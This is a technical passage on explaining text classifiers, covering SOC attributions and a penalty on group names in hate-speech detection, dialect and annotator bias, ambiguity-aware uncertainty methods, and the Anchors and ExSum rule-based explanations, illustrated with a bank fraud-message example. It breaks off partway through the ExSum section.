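Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used word scores both to find the bias and to reduce it. They needed a score for what a name does in general, which leave-one-out can't provide because it depends on every other word in the sentence. They chose sampling and occlusion (SOC), a method that Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, had developed for scoring words and phrases. It works as follows:

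1. Choose a word or phrase $p$ in a sentence, and blank out the $N$ words around it.
2. Have a language model fill the blanks with words that fit $p$ and the rest of the sentence.
3. Run the classifier on the new sentence, then again with padding tokens in place of $p$, and record the difference.
4. Repeat with other fillings and average the differences.

If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of fillings, $\hat{x}_\delta$ is one of them and $x_{-\delta}$ is the sentence without the blanked-out words, the score is

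$$\phi(p)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{\hat{x}_\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\bigl[s(x_{-\delta};\hat{x}_\delta)-s(x_{-\delta}\setminus p;\hat{x}_\delta)\bigr]$$

Here $s$ is the classifier's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate", so the classifier labels a text as hate when $s$ is positive. SOC keeps the word and replaces its neighbours, which is the reverse of the input marginalization of Kim and colleagues.

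Suppose a classifier flags "My Muslim neighbours brought soup", and the language model suggests three other versions:

| Version | Score with "Muslim" | Score with "Muslim" masked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Muslim doctors brought soup | +0.4 | −2.6 | +3.0 |
| The Muslim students brought soup | +0.2 | −2.2 | +2.4 |
| Some Muslim volunteers brought soup | +0.6 | −2.4 | +3.0 |

The SOC score for "Muslim" is the average, +2.8. None of the three sentences is hateful, but the name pushes all their scores above zero, so the fault lies in how the classifier treats the name, not in the neighbouring words.

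Jin and colleagues tested SOC partly by comparing its word scores with the weights of a simple linear classifier. With BERT on SST-2, the correlation was 0.63 for SOC and 0.22 for ordinary occlusion, which masks the word without changing its neighbours. But a linear classifier gives a word the same weight in every text, so this test favours scores that ignore context. Jin and colleagues describe SOC as a global method, one that reveals a model's average behaviour.

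That average is less useful for a word with several senses. In "My phone won't hold a charge", the language model might replace "phone won't hold a" with "bank won't refund the", so that "charge" means a payment. The SOC score would then average over both senses, as the mean score for "sick" did.

### A penalty on group names

Kennedy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two datasets. One had 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the American far right; annotators had marked 2,027 of these posts as hateful. The other had 7,896 sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, 1,059 of them hateful. The researchers also trained a linear classifier on the Gab posts and picked 25 group names from its most heavily weighted words, including "muslim", "jews", "gay", "black", "white" and "women".

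They then added a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}'+\alpha\sum_{w\in x\cap S}[\phi(w)]^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}'$ is the usual loss for wrong labels, $S$ is the list of group names, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum covers every listed name in the text $x$. For the soup sentence, a score of +2.8 and an $\alpha$ of 0.1 add $0.1\times 2.8^2=0.78$ to the loss. Training can reduce this penalty only by bringing the name's average effect closer to zero. Computing the penalty made each pass through the Gab data take about four times as long, even with only five fillings per name.

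To count false positives, the researchers collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles, balanced across the 25 names. They assumed that none was hate speech, apart from quotations, so they counted any flagged article as an error. Plain BERT flagged 22% of them. One flagged text said that many Africans feared hatred between black people more than any other ethnic hatred.

The table shows the results for classifiers trained on Gab. F1 measures how well they found hate speech in other Gab posts. The last two columns come from Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, who repeated most of the experiments with the original code:

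| Training method | F1, original | Articles flagged, original | F1, repeat | Articles flagged, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 67.9% | 22.2% | 60.1% | 29.5% |
| Group names deleted from all texts | 63.4% | 10.2% | 57.8% | 15.7% |
| Penalty on occlusion scores, α = 0.1 | 64.1% | 10.6% | 56.5% | 9.8% |
| Penalty on SOC scores, α = 0.1 | 69.5% | 16.8% | 64.2% | 25.4% |
| Penalty on SOC scores, α = 1.0 | 66.7% | 9.9% | not reported | not reported |

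In the original experiments, the stronger SOC penalty cut false positives by more than half and lowered F1 by about one point. Deleting the names cut false positives just as much but lowered F1 by more than four points, mainly because the classifier missed more hate speech. With the weaker penalty, F1 rose slightly, but by less than it varied between training runs. The paper's claim that the method reduces false positives while "maintaining or improving" performance is therefore fair for the weaker penalty, but the large reduction in false positives came with a small drop in F1.

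The penalty also changed which words mattered most. Before it, "jews", "islam" and "muslim" were among the 20 words with the highest average SOC scores on Gab. Afterwards, none of the listed group names was in the top 20. The new entries included "poisoned", "infection" and "rotting", as one would hope for a classifier meant to detect dehumanising language, but also "stayed" and "alive", and it is hard to see why those should indicate hate. The earlier list also included "nitrous" and "niro", probably because BERT splits words into pieces and both share a piece with a racial slur.

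The gains were smaller on Stormfront, where plain BERT flagged only 7.7% of a smaller set of articles and the stronger penalty reduced this to 4.6%. Purohit and colleagues list the Stormfront improvement among the claims they confirmed, but in their own table the share of articles flagged rose from 8.1% to 9.1%. They also say they could not confirm that, on Gab, the penalty's main advantage over deleting names is that the classifier catches more hate speech. Their figures do support this claim, since the classifier caught 66% of hateful posts with the penalty and 56% with the names deleted, although both figures were lower than in the original. They lacked the time to repeat the SOC runs as often as they wanted, and the fall from 29.5% to 25.4% in the table is within the variation between runs. Overall, the repeat gives modest support for the Gab results and none for a reduction in false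 positives on Stormfront.

### When a group name should count

A group name should sometimes get a high score rather than one near zero. "Landlords are parasites" is abusive, but hate-speech policies usually cover only attacks on people for traits such as religion, race or sexuality. "Muslims are parasites" is hate speech under any of these policies. Replacing "Landlords" with "Muslims" changes the correct label, so a good classifier should give "Muslims" a high score in that sentence.

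Kennedy and colleagues agree that a classifier must not ignore the names, and argue that their penalty leaves room for context because it limits only a name's average effect. Suppose a name appears in four contexts, one of them an insult. In a good classifier, the name adds 4 to the hate score in the insult and nothing in the other three. Its average effect is 1, so the SOC penalty is $\alpha\times 1^2=\alpha$. Penalising the occlusion score in each sentence separately would give an average penalty of $\alpha\times(16+0+0+0)/4=4\alpha$. SOC therefore penalises correct use of the name less, but still penalises it. Training could remove the penalty by making the effects +3, −1, −1 and −1, and the name would then count as evidence against hate in ordinary sentences.

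The average would now be zero, which explains "Muslims are parasites" poorly. A moderator who saw that zero next to "Muslims" would conclude that the name had not affected the classifier's output, when it had added 3. Because the sentence is so short, SOC would also replace every word except "Muslims", including the insult. Leave-one-out is therefore the better choice for a dispute over one post, although SOC is better for finding a pattern in the classifier's output across thousands of posts.

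A bank could have the same problem with the names of countries. If many fraud reports in its training data mentioned Nigeria, its classifier might flag "Can I use my card in Nigeria?", and a high average SOC score for "Nigeria" would reveal this. But in "Someone paid for a hotel in Nigeria and I've never left Leeds", the country is part of the evidence of fraud. After adding a penalty, the bank should check both kinds of message, not just the number of false alarms.

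This method cannot handle some hateful posts. Kennedy and colleagues quote one whose first sentence mentions criticism of Donald Trump for insulting Haiti, El Salvador and Africa, and whose second says he was telling the truth. No word or phrase in the second sentence is hateful by itself, so a classifier would have to connect that sentence with the insult in the first.

### Dialect and the limits of a label

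Classifiers can also penalise the way a group writes. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them. The researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its words and trained a classifier on the HateBase tweets. Among tweets that annotators had considered inoffensive, the classifier wrongly labelled 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white Americans. On a second dataset, the rates of wrong "abusive" labels were 26% and 4.5%. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found a bias in the same direction with classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

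A penalty on 25 names would not fix this, because a dialect consists of many words and grammatical habits. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) instead uses adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the dialect from the classifier's internal vectors and the classifier is trained to make those predictions fail.

The labels are also in doubt. Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. Without further information, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". This fell to 33.1% when the researchers told workers the likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Because the tweets were the same each time, the experiment shows that information outside a text can change its label, although three-quarters of the workers who gave their race were white, and a different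 group might have answered differently. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that annotators' beliefs matter too. On anti-Black posts, the scores of Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, were closer to the ratings of annotators who held more racist beliefs.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in pride or friendship, are the clearest case. Their meaning can depend on who is speaking, which a post often doesn't reveal. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 300 posts containing the n-word, the f-word (the slur for gay men) or the b-word. They asked members of the communities concerned whether a moderation system should report each post, once assuming that the author belonged to the group and once assuming an outsider. For the n-word, the average gap between Perspective's score and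 the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if not, so the scores fitted the assumption of an outsider better.

The annotators also disagreed with one another about what kind of reclamation, if any, a post contained. Their Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.05 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. There were only about six to nine annotators per slur, mostly recruited through AI research networks, so these figures are weak evidence about whole communities. But they do show that asking members of the group doesn't guarantee a single correct label. Some posts also involved ordinary ambiguity. In one, the f-word was British slang for cigarettes, and in others the b-word referred to a female dog or meant "complain". Context can resolve cases like these, but it doesn't identify who wrote the post.

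### Moderation models in 2025 and 2026

Newer models still make these errors. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five openly available systems on HateCheck, a published set of short test cases. The harmless cases resembled hate speech on the surface, and included neutral mentions of groups, reclaimed slurs, harmless swearing and replies that quoted hate in order to condemn it. The hateful cases contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. These are the results in English:

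| System | Harmless cases flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% |

The last three are language models from 2025 built for moderation. They missed far less hate than the older kinds of system, and the larger Qwen3Guard also raised the fewest false alarms. PolyGuard flagged most of the harmless cases, but it was slightly better than the larger Qwen3Guard at scoring hateful cases above harmless ones (AUC 0.87 compared with 0.84). Raising its threshold would therefore remove many of its false alarms, but PolyGuard would then miss more hate. Individual human annotators did better than both models, reaching 0.99 on a comparable measure.

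The keyword list's results show why deleting group names is a poor remedy. Most of the implicit hate it caught contained words such as "gay" and "black", but the same words caused many of its false alarms. For the language models, the overall rates don't show how many errors came from names, since neutral mentions of groups were only one kind of harmless case. The test is also a limited measure of moderation. The three language models are meant to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts, and two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems.

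Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four moderation models and four general-purpose ones on the 300 posts with slurs. They measured each model's agreement with the annotators' majority vote using Cohen's kappa, which is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and for the n-word it was negative for nearly every model. WildGuard, another model designed for chatbot requests, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

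WildGuard clearly failed, but the low kappa values are harder to interpret. The annotators barely agreed with one another, so their majority vote is a noisy standard. They agreed least about reclaimed uses of the n-word, where the models also did worst. The study therefore can't separate the models' mistakes from the effects of unreliable labels. Its general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the newest ones. A better model might recognise song lyrics or a joke between friends more often, but if a post contains no clue about its author, the platform would have to supply that information or send the post to a human reviewer.

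## Texts that support two readings

In a few messages to the bank, the neighbouring words don't determine what "charge" means. "I had nothing to do with this charge" could come from a customer who has found a payment they don't recognise or one who faces a criminal accusation. The text doesn't contain enough information for any classifier to tell which sense is meant.

Messages like this involve three kinds of uncertainty that are easy to confuse. Readers may disagree about what the text means or which label it deserves. The model may spread its probability over several labels. The explanation may vary from run to run, as SHAP scores do. Each can occur without the others. For example, staff could split evenly over a message even though the classifier scores it at 0.99 and the explanation is the same every time.

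### Two messages with a score of 0.50

Suppose the classifier would output 0.95 if the message clearly concerned a payment and 0.05 if it clearly concerned an accusation. If both readings are equally likely, a sensible output is the average, 0.50. Training pushes the classifier towards 0.50 if half of the similar messages in its data were fraud reports, although it might instead output something near 0.95, based on the more common meaning.

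Another customer writes "My son made this charge without asking me". Everybody understands this message, but staff could reasonably disagree about whether a purchase by a relative counts as fraud. Suppose it also gets 0.50. An empty message scores 0.10, so SHAP has 0.40 to divide among the words of each message, and might do it like this:

| Text | Fraud score | "charge" | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|
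| I had nothing to do with this charge | 0.50 | +0.25 | +0.15 |
| The same message, about a payment | 0.95 | +0.55 | +0.30 |
| The same message, about an accusation | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| My son made this charge without asking me | 0.50 | +0.25 | +0.15 |

The heat maps for the two customers' messages would look alike. Only the middle rows show that the first +0.25 is an average of a large effect under one reading and almost no effect under the other. The bank would produce those rows by replacing "charge" with "card payment" and then with "criminal charge", and explaining each version separately. Writing "card payment" in the message about the son would leave its score near 0.50. New wording can itself change a score, so the bank should try several wordings of each reading.

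Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, use a formula that expresses the same difference as a number. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which for two labels is 1 bit at 0.50 and 0 when the model is certain. If $x$ is the message, $Y$ the label and $C$ the intended reading, then

$$H(Y\mid x)=I(Y;C\mid x)+\mathbb{E}_{c}\bigl[H(Y\mid x,c)\bigr]$$

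The first term on the right is the average uncertainty removed by specifying the reading, and the second is the uncertainty that remains. The model starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about each message. For the ambiguous message, either reading leaves 0.29 bits, so the ambiguity accounts for 0.71 bits. For the message about the son, the full 1 bit remains. The formula works only if a person or another model supplies the possible readings and their probabilities.

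### AmbiEnt

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, an early benchmark for such texts. It has 1,645 pairs of sentences and uses the same three labels as SNLI (entailment, contradiction and neutral), but gives each pair a set of labels instead of one. About 35% of the pairs are ambiguous, and these include a rewritten version for each reading. The researchers wrote or collected 142 pairs themselves, and a language model generated the rest. Two linguistics students annotated each pair, and a researcher reconciled their answers.

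One pair consists of "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are not a couple". When nine crowd workers had to choose one label, five chose "neutral" and four chose "contradiction". After the researchers changed the first sentence to say that John and Anna are married to each other, all nine chose "contradiction". Across the ambiguous pairs, agreement rose from a kappa of 0.12 to 0.67.

Ambiguity therefore explains most of the disagreement about these pairs. Annotators had marked the pairs as ambiguous because their readings call for different labels, so the experiment doesn't measure how much disagreement ambiguity explains in ordinary data. The workers also had to recognise readings rather than think of them. They accepted 96.7% of the true readings, but also 46.7% of the decoys, which were loose paraphrases of the original sentence.

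The models of the time did much worse:

| Task | Best model | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write out the readings and their labels | GPT-4 | 32% correct | 90% for the dataset's own versions |
| Judge statements about what a sentence can mean | GPT-4 | 63% correct | 50% by guessing |
| Predict the exact set of labels | A fine-tuned RoBERTa | 43.6% correct | 14.3% by guessing |

GPT-4 also gave contradictory answers. For 76% of the pairs of readings, it answered that the sentence could mean either one, but also that it could *only* mean the first and could *only* mean the second. The 32% figure is rough because it comes from only 50 examples.

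Newer models are better at detecting ambiguous AmbiEnt pairs. With GPT-5.4 mini, Lee and colleagues' method ranked ambiguous pairs above clear ones with an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.59 for the best competing method. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, their method reached 0.76. These results aren't comparable with GPT-4's 32%, since detecting an ambiguity is easier than writing out both meanings. Both newer models are also smaller versions, which may do worse than the strongest ones.

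In *Correct-Detect*, Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on sentences where "he" or "she" could refer to either of two people. With simple prompts, the models could identify the right person in clear sentences or detect the unclear ones, but could not do both well at once.

### Disagreement that remains

Even experts disagree about which readings are possible. When four of AmbiEnt's researchers labelled the same 50 pairs, their agreement was 0.65 on whether a pair's labels should include "entailment" and only 0.44 for "neutral". People also disagree about texts that are supposed to be clear. Shore and colleagues report that when a sentence was designed to favour one person as the meaning of "he" or "she", human annotators chose that person only 77% of the time, even counting answers given with some doubt.

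Annotators sometimes disagree even when no word is ambiguous. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) reproduces an example from ChaosNLI, a dataset that records the split of annotators' votes. In the first sentence, economists tire of clever analyses and turn to data collection. In the second, they tire of data collection as well. The votes were 45% for entailment, 38% for contradiction and 17% for neutral. Many annotators probably missed the reversal. Keeping only the most popular label would leave "entailment", which looks like a mistake.

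Liu and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement, and whether there is a single correct label depends on the source. If the text is ambiguous, as in "I had nothing to do with this charge", no label is correct until somebody establishes which reading was meant, so the bank should record both labels and the reading that goes with each. If the task is poorly defined, as with the son's purchase, one label will be correct once the bank decides whether such purchases count as fraud. If annotators differ in their attitudes, as they do about offensive language, there may be no single correct label.

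The usual alternative to a single label is to train a model to predict how annotators' votes will divide. This shows disagreement that a majority vote hides, but it doesn't distinguish the bank's two messages, since an even split fits both. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that datasets should record the reason for uncertainty when it comes from the text. This seems right for the bank because the two messages need different responses.

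### Explaining the uncertainty itself

Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *CUE*, look for the words that make a classifier unsure of its label. They insert a small network between the vector $e$ that a trained classifier computes for a text and the layer that predicts the label. The network compresses $e$ into 100 numbers and rebuilds it as $e'$. It learns by minimising

$$\gamma_1\|e'-e\|^2+\gamma_2\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}'\,\|\,\hat{y})-\gamma_3 H(\hat{y}')+\gamma_4 L_o$$

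The first two terms keep the rebuilt vector and its prediction $\hat{y}'$ close to the originals. The third rewards a less certain prediction, and the last term keeps the 100 dimensions independent of one another. The difference $e'-e$ therefore shows which changes make the classifier less certain. CUE finds the dimensions that contribute most to this difference and highlights the tokens whose vectors align with them.

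In one example, an online commenter complains that the moderators "have itchy trigger fingers". BERT labelled the comment "disappointment" with a probability of 0.28, but the correct label was "disapproval". CUE highlighted the idiom, and when the researchers replaced it with more common words with the same meaning, the classifier became more confident. A method that finds phrases used in an unusual sense should produce this result.

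The evidence that CUE generally finds the right words is limited to selected examples. Most of the paper's results concern calibration, meaning how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. Li and colleagues claim that CUE has the lowest calibration error for every task and base model, but their table shows this for only 13 of the 16 combinations, counting one tie. Better calibration also doesn't prove that the highlighted words caused the uncertainty. When Li and colleagues tested their ranking of the dimensions by removing them one group at a time, they found a clear pattern on three datasets but not on CoLA, where the classifier, like the bank's, has only two labels.

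Some newer methods instead explain the uncertainty that comes from too little training data. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) uses classifiers that can assign probability to a group of labels without dividing it among them. Such a classifier might give 0.1 to "fraud report", 0.1 to "other" and 0.8 to "one or the other". The probability of fraud then lies between 0.1 and 0.9, a range of width 0.8, and XU-RS scores each token by its effect on that width.

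On 100 medical exam questions, blanking out the highest-scoring token changed the width by about 0.04 more than blanking out a random one, a small but measurable effect. A low probability for the chosen answer was a better guide to the classifier's errors than the width was. In a separate check on four invented cases, taking more samples hardly changed the ranking of tokens. But the scores missed their correct total by a median of 0.065, well above the tolerance of 0.01, so a stable heat map can still contain inaccurate numbers.

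*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) evaluates methods that explain a model's uncertainty by training several models and scoring each feature by how much its attribution varies between them. These methods would fail on the bank's ambiguous message if every model gave it 0.50 and the same word scores, because the variation would be zero even though readers were evenly split. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, how to carry uncertainty from training into attributions is still an open question.

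ShaQ, a method from Lee and colleagues, is better suited to words with several senses. One language model marks the ambiguous phrases in a text, and another writes possible clarifications of each. A third answers the question under every combination of clarifications, and a fourth groups answers with the same meaning. ShaQ then uses Shapley values to divide the uncertainty caused by ambiguity (the first term in the formula above) among the phrases.

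Shapley values matter here because clarifying one phrase can also clarify another. If a man in a suit walks into a bank, he could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a business or a riverbank. Learning that he is a bank robber rules out the river. Leave-one-out measures what each phrase adds after all the others are clear, so it misses much of the information they share. On AmbiEnt with GPT-5.4 mini, the leave-one-out version of ShaQ had an AUC of 0.49, no better than chance.

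For the bank's message, CUE could at most show that "charge" caused the uncertainty, whereas ShaQ would also produce the two clarifications, "payment" and "accusation". However, ShaQ considers only the readings that a language model generates, and its practical benefit looks modest so far. When a simulated user rewrote ambiguous questions with ShaQ's help, the edits were shorter than with other methods (5.5 words compared with 6.5 to 7.5), but the entropy of the answers fell by only 0.04.

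### Ambiguous words and missing details

A word with several senses may be a smaller problem for a language model than a missing detail. *What Makes a Good Query?* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied 369,837 questions from 13 datasets. A language model checked each question for 17 linguistic features, GPT-4o answered six paraphrases of it, and the researchers counted the wrong answers. A lack of specificity multiplied the odds of a question being in a riskier group by 2.38, while a polysemous word multiplied them by 1.10. If 20% of otherwise similar questions were in the riskiest group, a lack of specificity would raise that share to 37%, and a polysemous word would raise it to 22%.

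The figures are correlations, and the study didn't test combinations of features, so it doesn't show how much harm a polysemous word does when the question is too vague to settle its meaning, which is the bank's problem. The paraphrases may also hide some of the effect. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model has to interpret a question before it can paraphrase it, and may remove the ambiguity in the process.

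*Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (Regneri, Scheller and Laue, 2026) gives a possible reason for the gap. It reports an experiment in which language models were trained on texts containing made-up words, some with several unrelated meanings and others with one broad meaning. The models' internal vectors separated the unrelated meanings but did not divide the broad ones. Context can help a model choose between two senses of "charge", but not if the customer has left out the detail that would show which one is meant.

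### When to ask and when to abstain

Chen and colleagues list three reasonable responses to an ambiguous question: ask what the user means, answer each reading, or state which reading the answer assumes. A classifier with two fixed labels can't do any of these, but the service around it can. The service needs to ask only if the readings lead to different labels. For example, "What is this charge for?" could be about a fee or a purchase, but neither reading makes it a fraud report.

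Asking the customer should also save more than it costs. Suppose missing a fraud report costs the bank £40, investigating a false alarm costs £10, and asking a question costs £1. Flagging "I had nothing to do with this charge" immediately has an expected cost of £5, since half of such messages are false alarms. If the bank asks first, it can flag the message when "charge" means a payment, at an expected cost of £0.50, and leave it unflagged when "charge" means an accusation, at £2. The average is £1.25, which rises to £2.25 with the cost of the question. For the message about the son, asking what "charge" means would leave the score at 0.50 and raise the expected cost from £5 to £6. The classifier should abstain on that message and pass it to staff until the bank has settled its policy. It should do the same with an ambiguous message if the customer can't be reached.

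It is hard to know which messages are ambiguous. Inconsistent answers alone don't establish ambiguity, because the model may just be unreliable. Chen and colleagues made small mechanical changes to questions, such as replacing "who" with "which person", and measured how much the answers varied. On text, their detectors had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.65, which is too weak to use alone. *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (2024) takes a more direct approach and treats a text as ambiguous if a clarified version reduces the model's entropy by more than a set amount. The bank could do this with its rewritten messages, but it should also compare the labels for both readings, because a single clarification can hide the other reading.

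A language model used as the classifier probably won't ask which reading is meant unless it is told to. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 tended to answer ambiguous queries immediately, often based on a wrong assumption. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions. This may be because tests scored only on accuracy reward guessing, an explanation that *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) takes from earlier work. On such a test, guessing the meaning of the bank's ambiguous message is right half the time and asking scores nothing, so the bank's own tests should give credit for asking.

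## Turning highlighted words into stated rules: Anchors and ExSum

People usually read a heat map to learn how the classifier will treat other messages too. If "charge" is red in three messages, the bank's staff will probably conclude that the classifier treats the word as a sign of fraud, and will expect the same in the fourth. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, showed how this inference can fail with LIME, their own earlier method. They explained a classifier's labels for two reviews, one containing "not" and "bad" and the other "not" and "good". In the first, "not" had a positive weight. A reader who applied that weight to the second review would expect "not" to push it towards "positive" too, but it didn't. Each explanation was accurate for its own sentence, but neither showed which other sentences it applied to.

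One remedy is to write the conclusion as a rule precise enough to check. Anchors does this for a classifier's labels, and a later framework, ExSum, does it for word scores.

### Anchors

An anchor is a set of words that almost always keeps the classifier's label the same as long as those words stay in the text. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is "not" and "bad", and the rule is that a text containing both words gets the label "positive". The rule doesn't cover texts with only one of them. It also doesn't divide the credit between the two words, which is what made their separate scores so confusing.

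The method tests a candidate anchor $A$ on variants of the original text $x$. In the published version, it replaces words outside the anchor with random words of the same part of speech, favouring similar ones. Let $D(z)$ be the distribution of variants and $D(z\mid A)$ the distribution of those that contain the anchor. If $f(z)$ is the label of variant $z$, and $A(z)$ is 1 when $z$ contains the anchor and 0 otherwise, then

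$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z\mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{cov}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\bigl[A(z)\bigr]$$

Precision is the share of variants containing the anchor that get the original label. Coverage is the share of all variants that contain the anchor. The method searches for the anchor with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95. The complete text always meets this threshold, but it is useless as an anchor because it covers almost nothing else.

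Even a short message has too many possible anchors to test them all, so the search builds them one word at a time. It starts with an empty rule, tries adding each word, keeps the ten most precise candidates and extends those. It compares candidates using an algorithm designed for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The algorithm runs the classifier on the candidates whose precision is hardest to tell apart, and stops when it can identify the most precise ones with enough confidence. A candidate becomes an anchor only when its precision is high enough with 95% confidence.

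An anchor can include conditions other than the presence of particular words. Ribeiro and colleagues also explained a system that labels each word in a sentence with its part of speech, and they allowed conditions on the neighbouring words' parts of speech. In "I want to play ball", the system labelled "play" a verb, and the anchor was that the previous word is a particle. In "I went to a play yesterday", it labelled "play" a noun, and the anchor was that the previous word is a determiner, such as "a". Each rule gives the context that produces one reading of an ambiguous word. The bank could do something similar for "charge" by allowing the condition "the message mentions a device".

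The researchers asked 26 students to predict what a model would do with new cases, or to answer "I don't know". None of the tasks was text classification. After one explanation of a model that predicts income, students with an anchor were right every time they made a prediction, compared with 68% of the time for students with a LIME explanation. But the anchor group made predictions for only 43% of the cases, compared with 89% for the LIME group. Of all the cases, therefore, the anchor group predicted 43% correctly and none wrongly, while the LIME group predicted about 61% correctly and about 28% wrongly. Anchors helped mainly by showing students when not to guess. The advantage in accuracy was large for two sets of questions about pictures, but absent for a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be re-arrested.

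### How the variants affect an anchor's precision

An anchor's precision depends on the variants as well as on the classifier. Suppose the bank tests "never" and "charge" as an anchor for "I never made this charge", which the classifier has flagged as a fraud report:

| Texts containing "never" and "charge" | Flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 variants with similar words ("I never approved that charge") | 97 | 0.97 |
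| 100 variants with a placeholder ("I never UNK this charge") | 88 | 0.88 |
| 200 real messages, including 50 about phone batteries | 152 | 0.76 |

At a threshold of 0.95, the two words are an anchor only in the first row. The real messages include "My phone never holds its charge", which the sampler is unlikely to produce by replacing words with similar ones.

The difference between the first two rows matters in practice. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) examined the published code and found that, by default, each word outside the anchor has a one-half probability of being replaced with the placeholder "UNK" rather than a similar word. The code can use BERT's suggestions instead, but Lopardo and colleagues expect most people to keep the default.

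The default also makes coverage uninformative, because any two-word anchor appears in a quarter of the variants if no word repeats. Lopardo and colleagues instead define coverage as the share of documents in a collection that contain the anchor, which is the figure the bank would need. One of their restaurant reviews has the anchor "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.

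They also proved that a word can drop out of an anchor by occurring too often. Their example is a simple classifier that labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". If "very" occurs $m$ times and is not in the anchor, at least one copy survives with probability $1-2^{-m}$, which is 0.938 for four copies and 0.969 for five. With five copies, "good" alone therefore passes the 0.95 threshold, and "very" disappears from the explanation although the classifier still requires it. The published code behaved nearly the same way. The same could happen to "charge" if an angry customer writes it five times.

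Anchors can also vary between runs. When a classifier is very confident, many sets of words pass the threshold, and the code picks among them more or less at random. Lopardo and colleagues found this with linear classifiers and with small neural networks that used word counts.

Even with good replacement words, the test doesn't cover every case the rule applies to. The variants of "This movie is not bad" have the same length as the original, so "not" always comes directly before "bad". But "Not only was the service slow, the food was bad" also contains both words, and the test doesn't support the rule's prediction that the classifier will label it positive. The bank should therefore check an anchor on real messages before relying on it.

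### ExSum

An anchor describes when a label stays the same, but not how the classifier uses a class of words. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022), short for "explanation summary", turns claims about word scores into rules and measures how often they hold. Each rule has an applicability function $a(u)$, which is 1 if the rule applies to the word $u$ in its text and 0 if it doesn't, and a behaviour function $b(u)$, which gives the range in which the word's score should fall. The rule is valid for that word when the word's actual score, $e(u)$, lies in $b(u)$.

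Three numbers describe the quality of a rule. Let $U$ be a word drawn by picking a random text and then a random word in it, and let $\mathbb{P}_E$ be the distribution of scores over all words. Then

$$\text{coverage}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[a(U)\bigr],\qquad \text{validity}=\Pr\bigl(e(U)\in b(U)\mid a(U)=1\bigr)$$

$$\text{sharpness}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,1-\mathbb{P}_E\bigl(b(U)\setminus\{e(U)\}\bigr)\mid a(U)=1\bigr]$$

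A rule's coverage is the share of words it applies to, and its validity is how often it is right about them. Its sharpness is roughly the share of all words' scores that fall outside the range it predicts. Sharpness is needed because a rule that allows every possible score is always valid but uninformative. The formula leaves out the word's own score so that a rule doesn't lose sharpness just because that exact value is common.

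Zhou and colleagues start with a film review that a RoBERTa classifier correctly labelled positive. SHAP gave "memorable" 0.48 and "for" −0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1. A reader might conclude that the classifier gives high scores to very positive words and ignores words like "for". As a rule, the claim about positive words is that any word more positive than "memorable", such as "flawless" or "charming", scores at least as high. (The dataset provides a sentiment rating for each word.) This rule covers 1.6% of words:

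| Predicted range | Validity | Sharpness | How often a random word's score is in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.479 to 1 | 3.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
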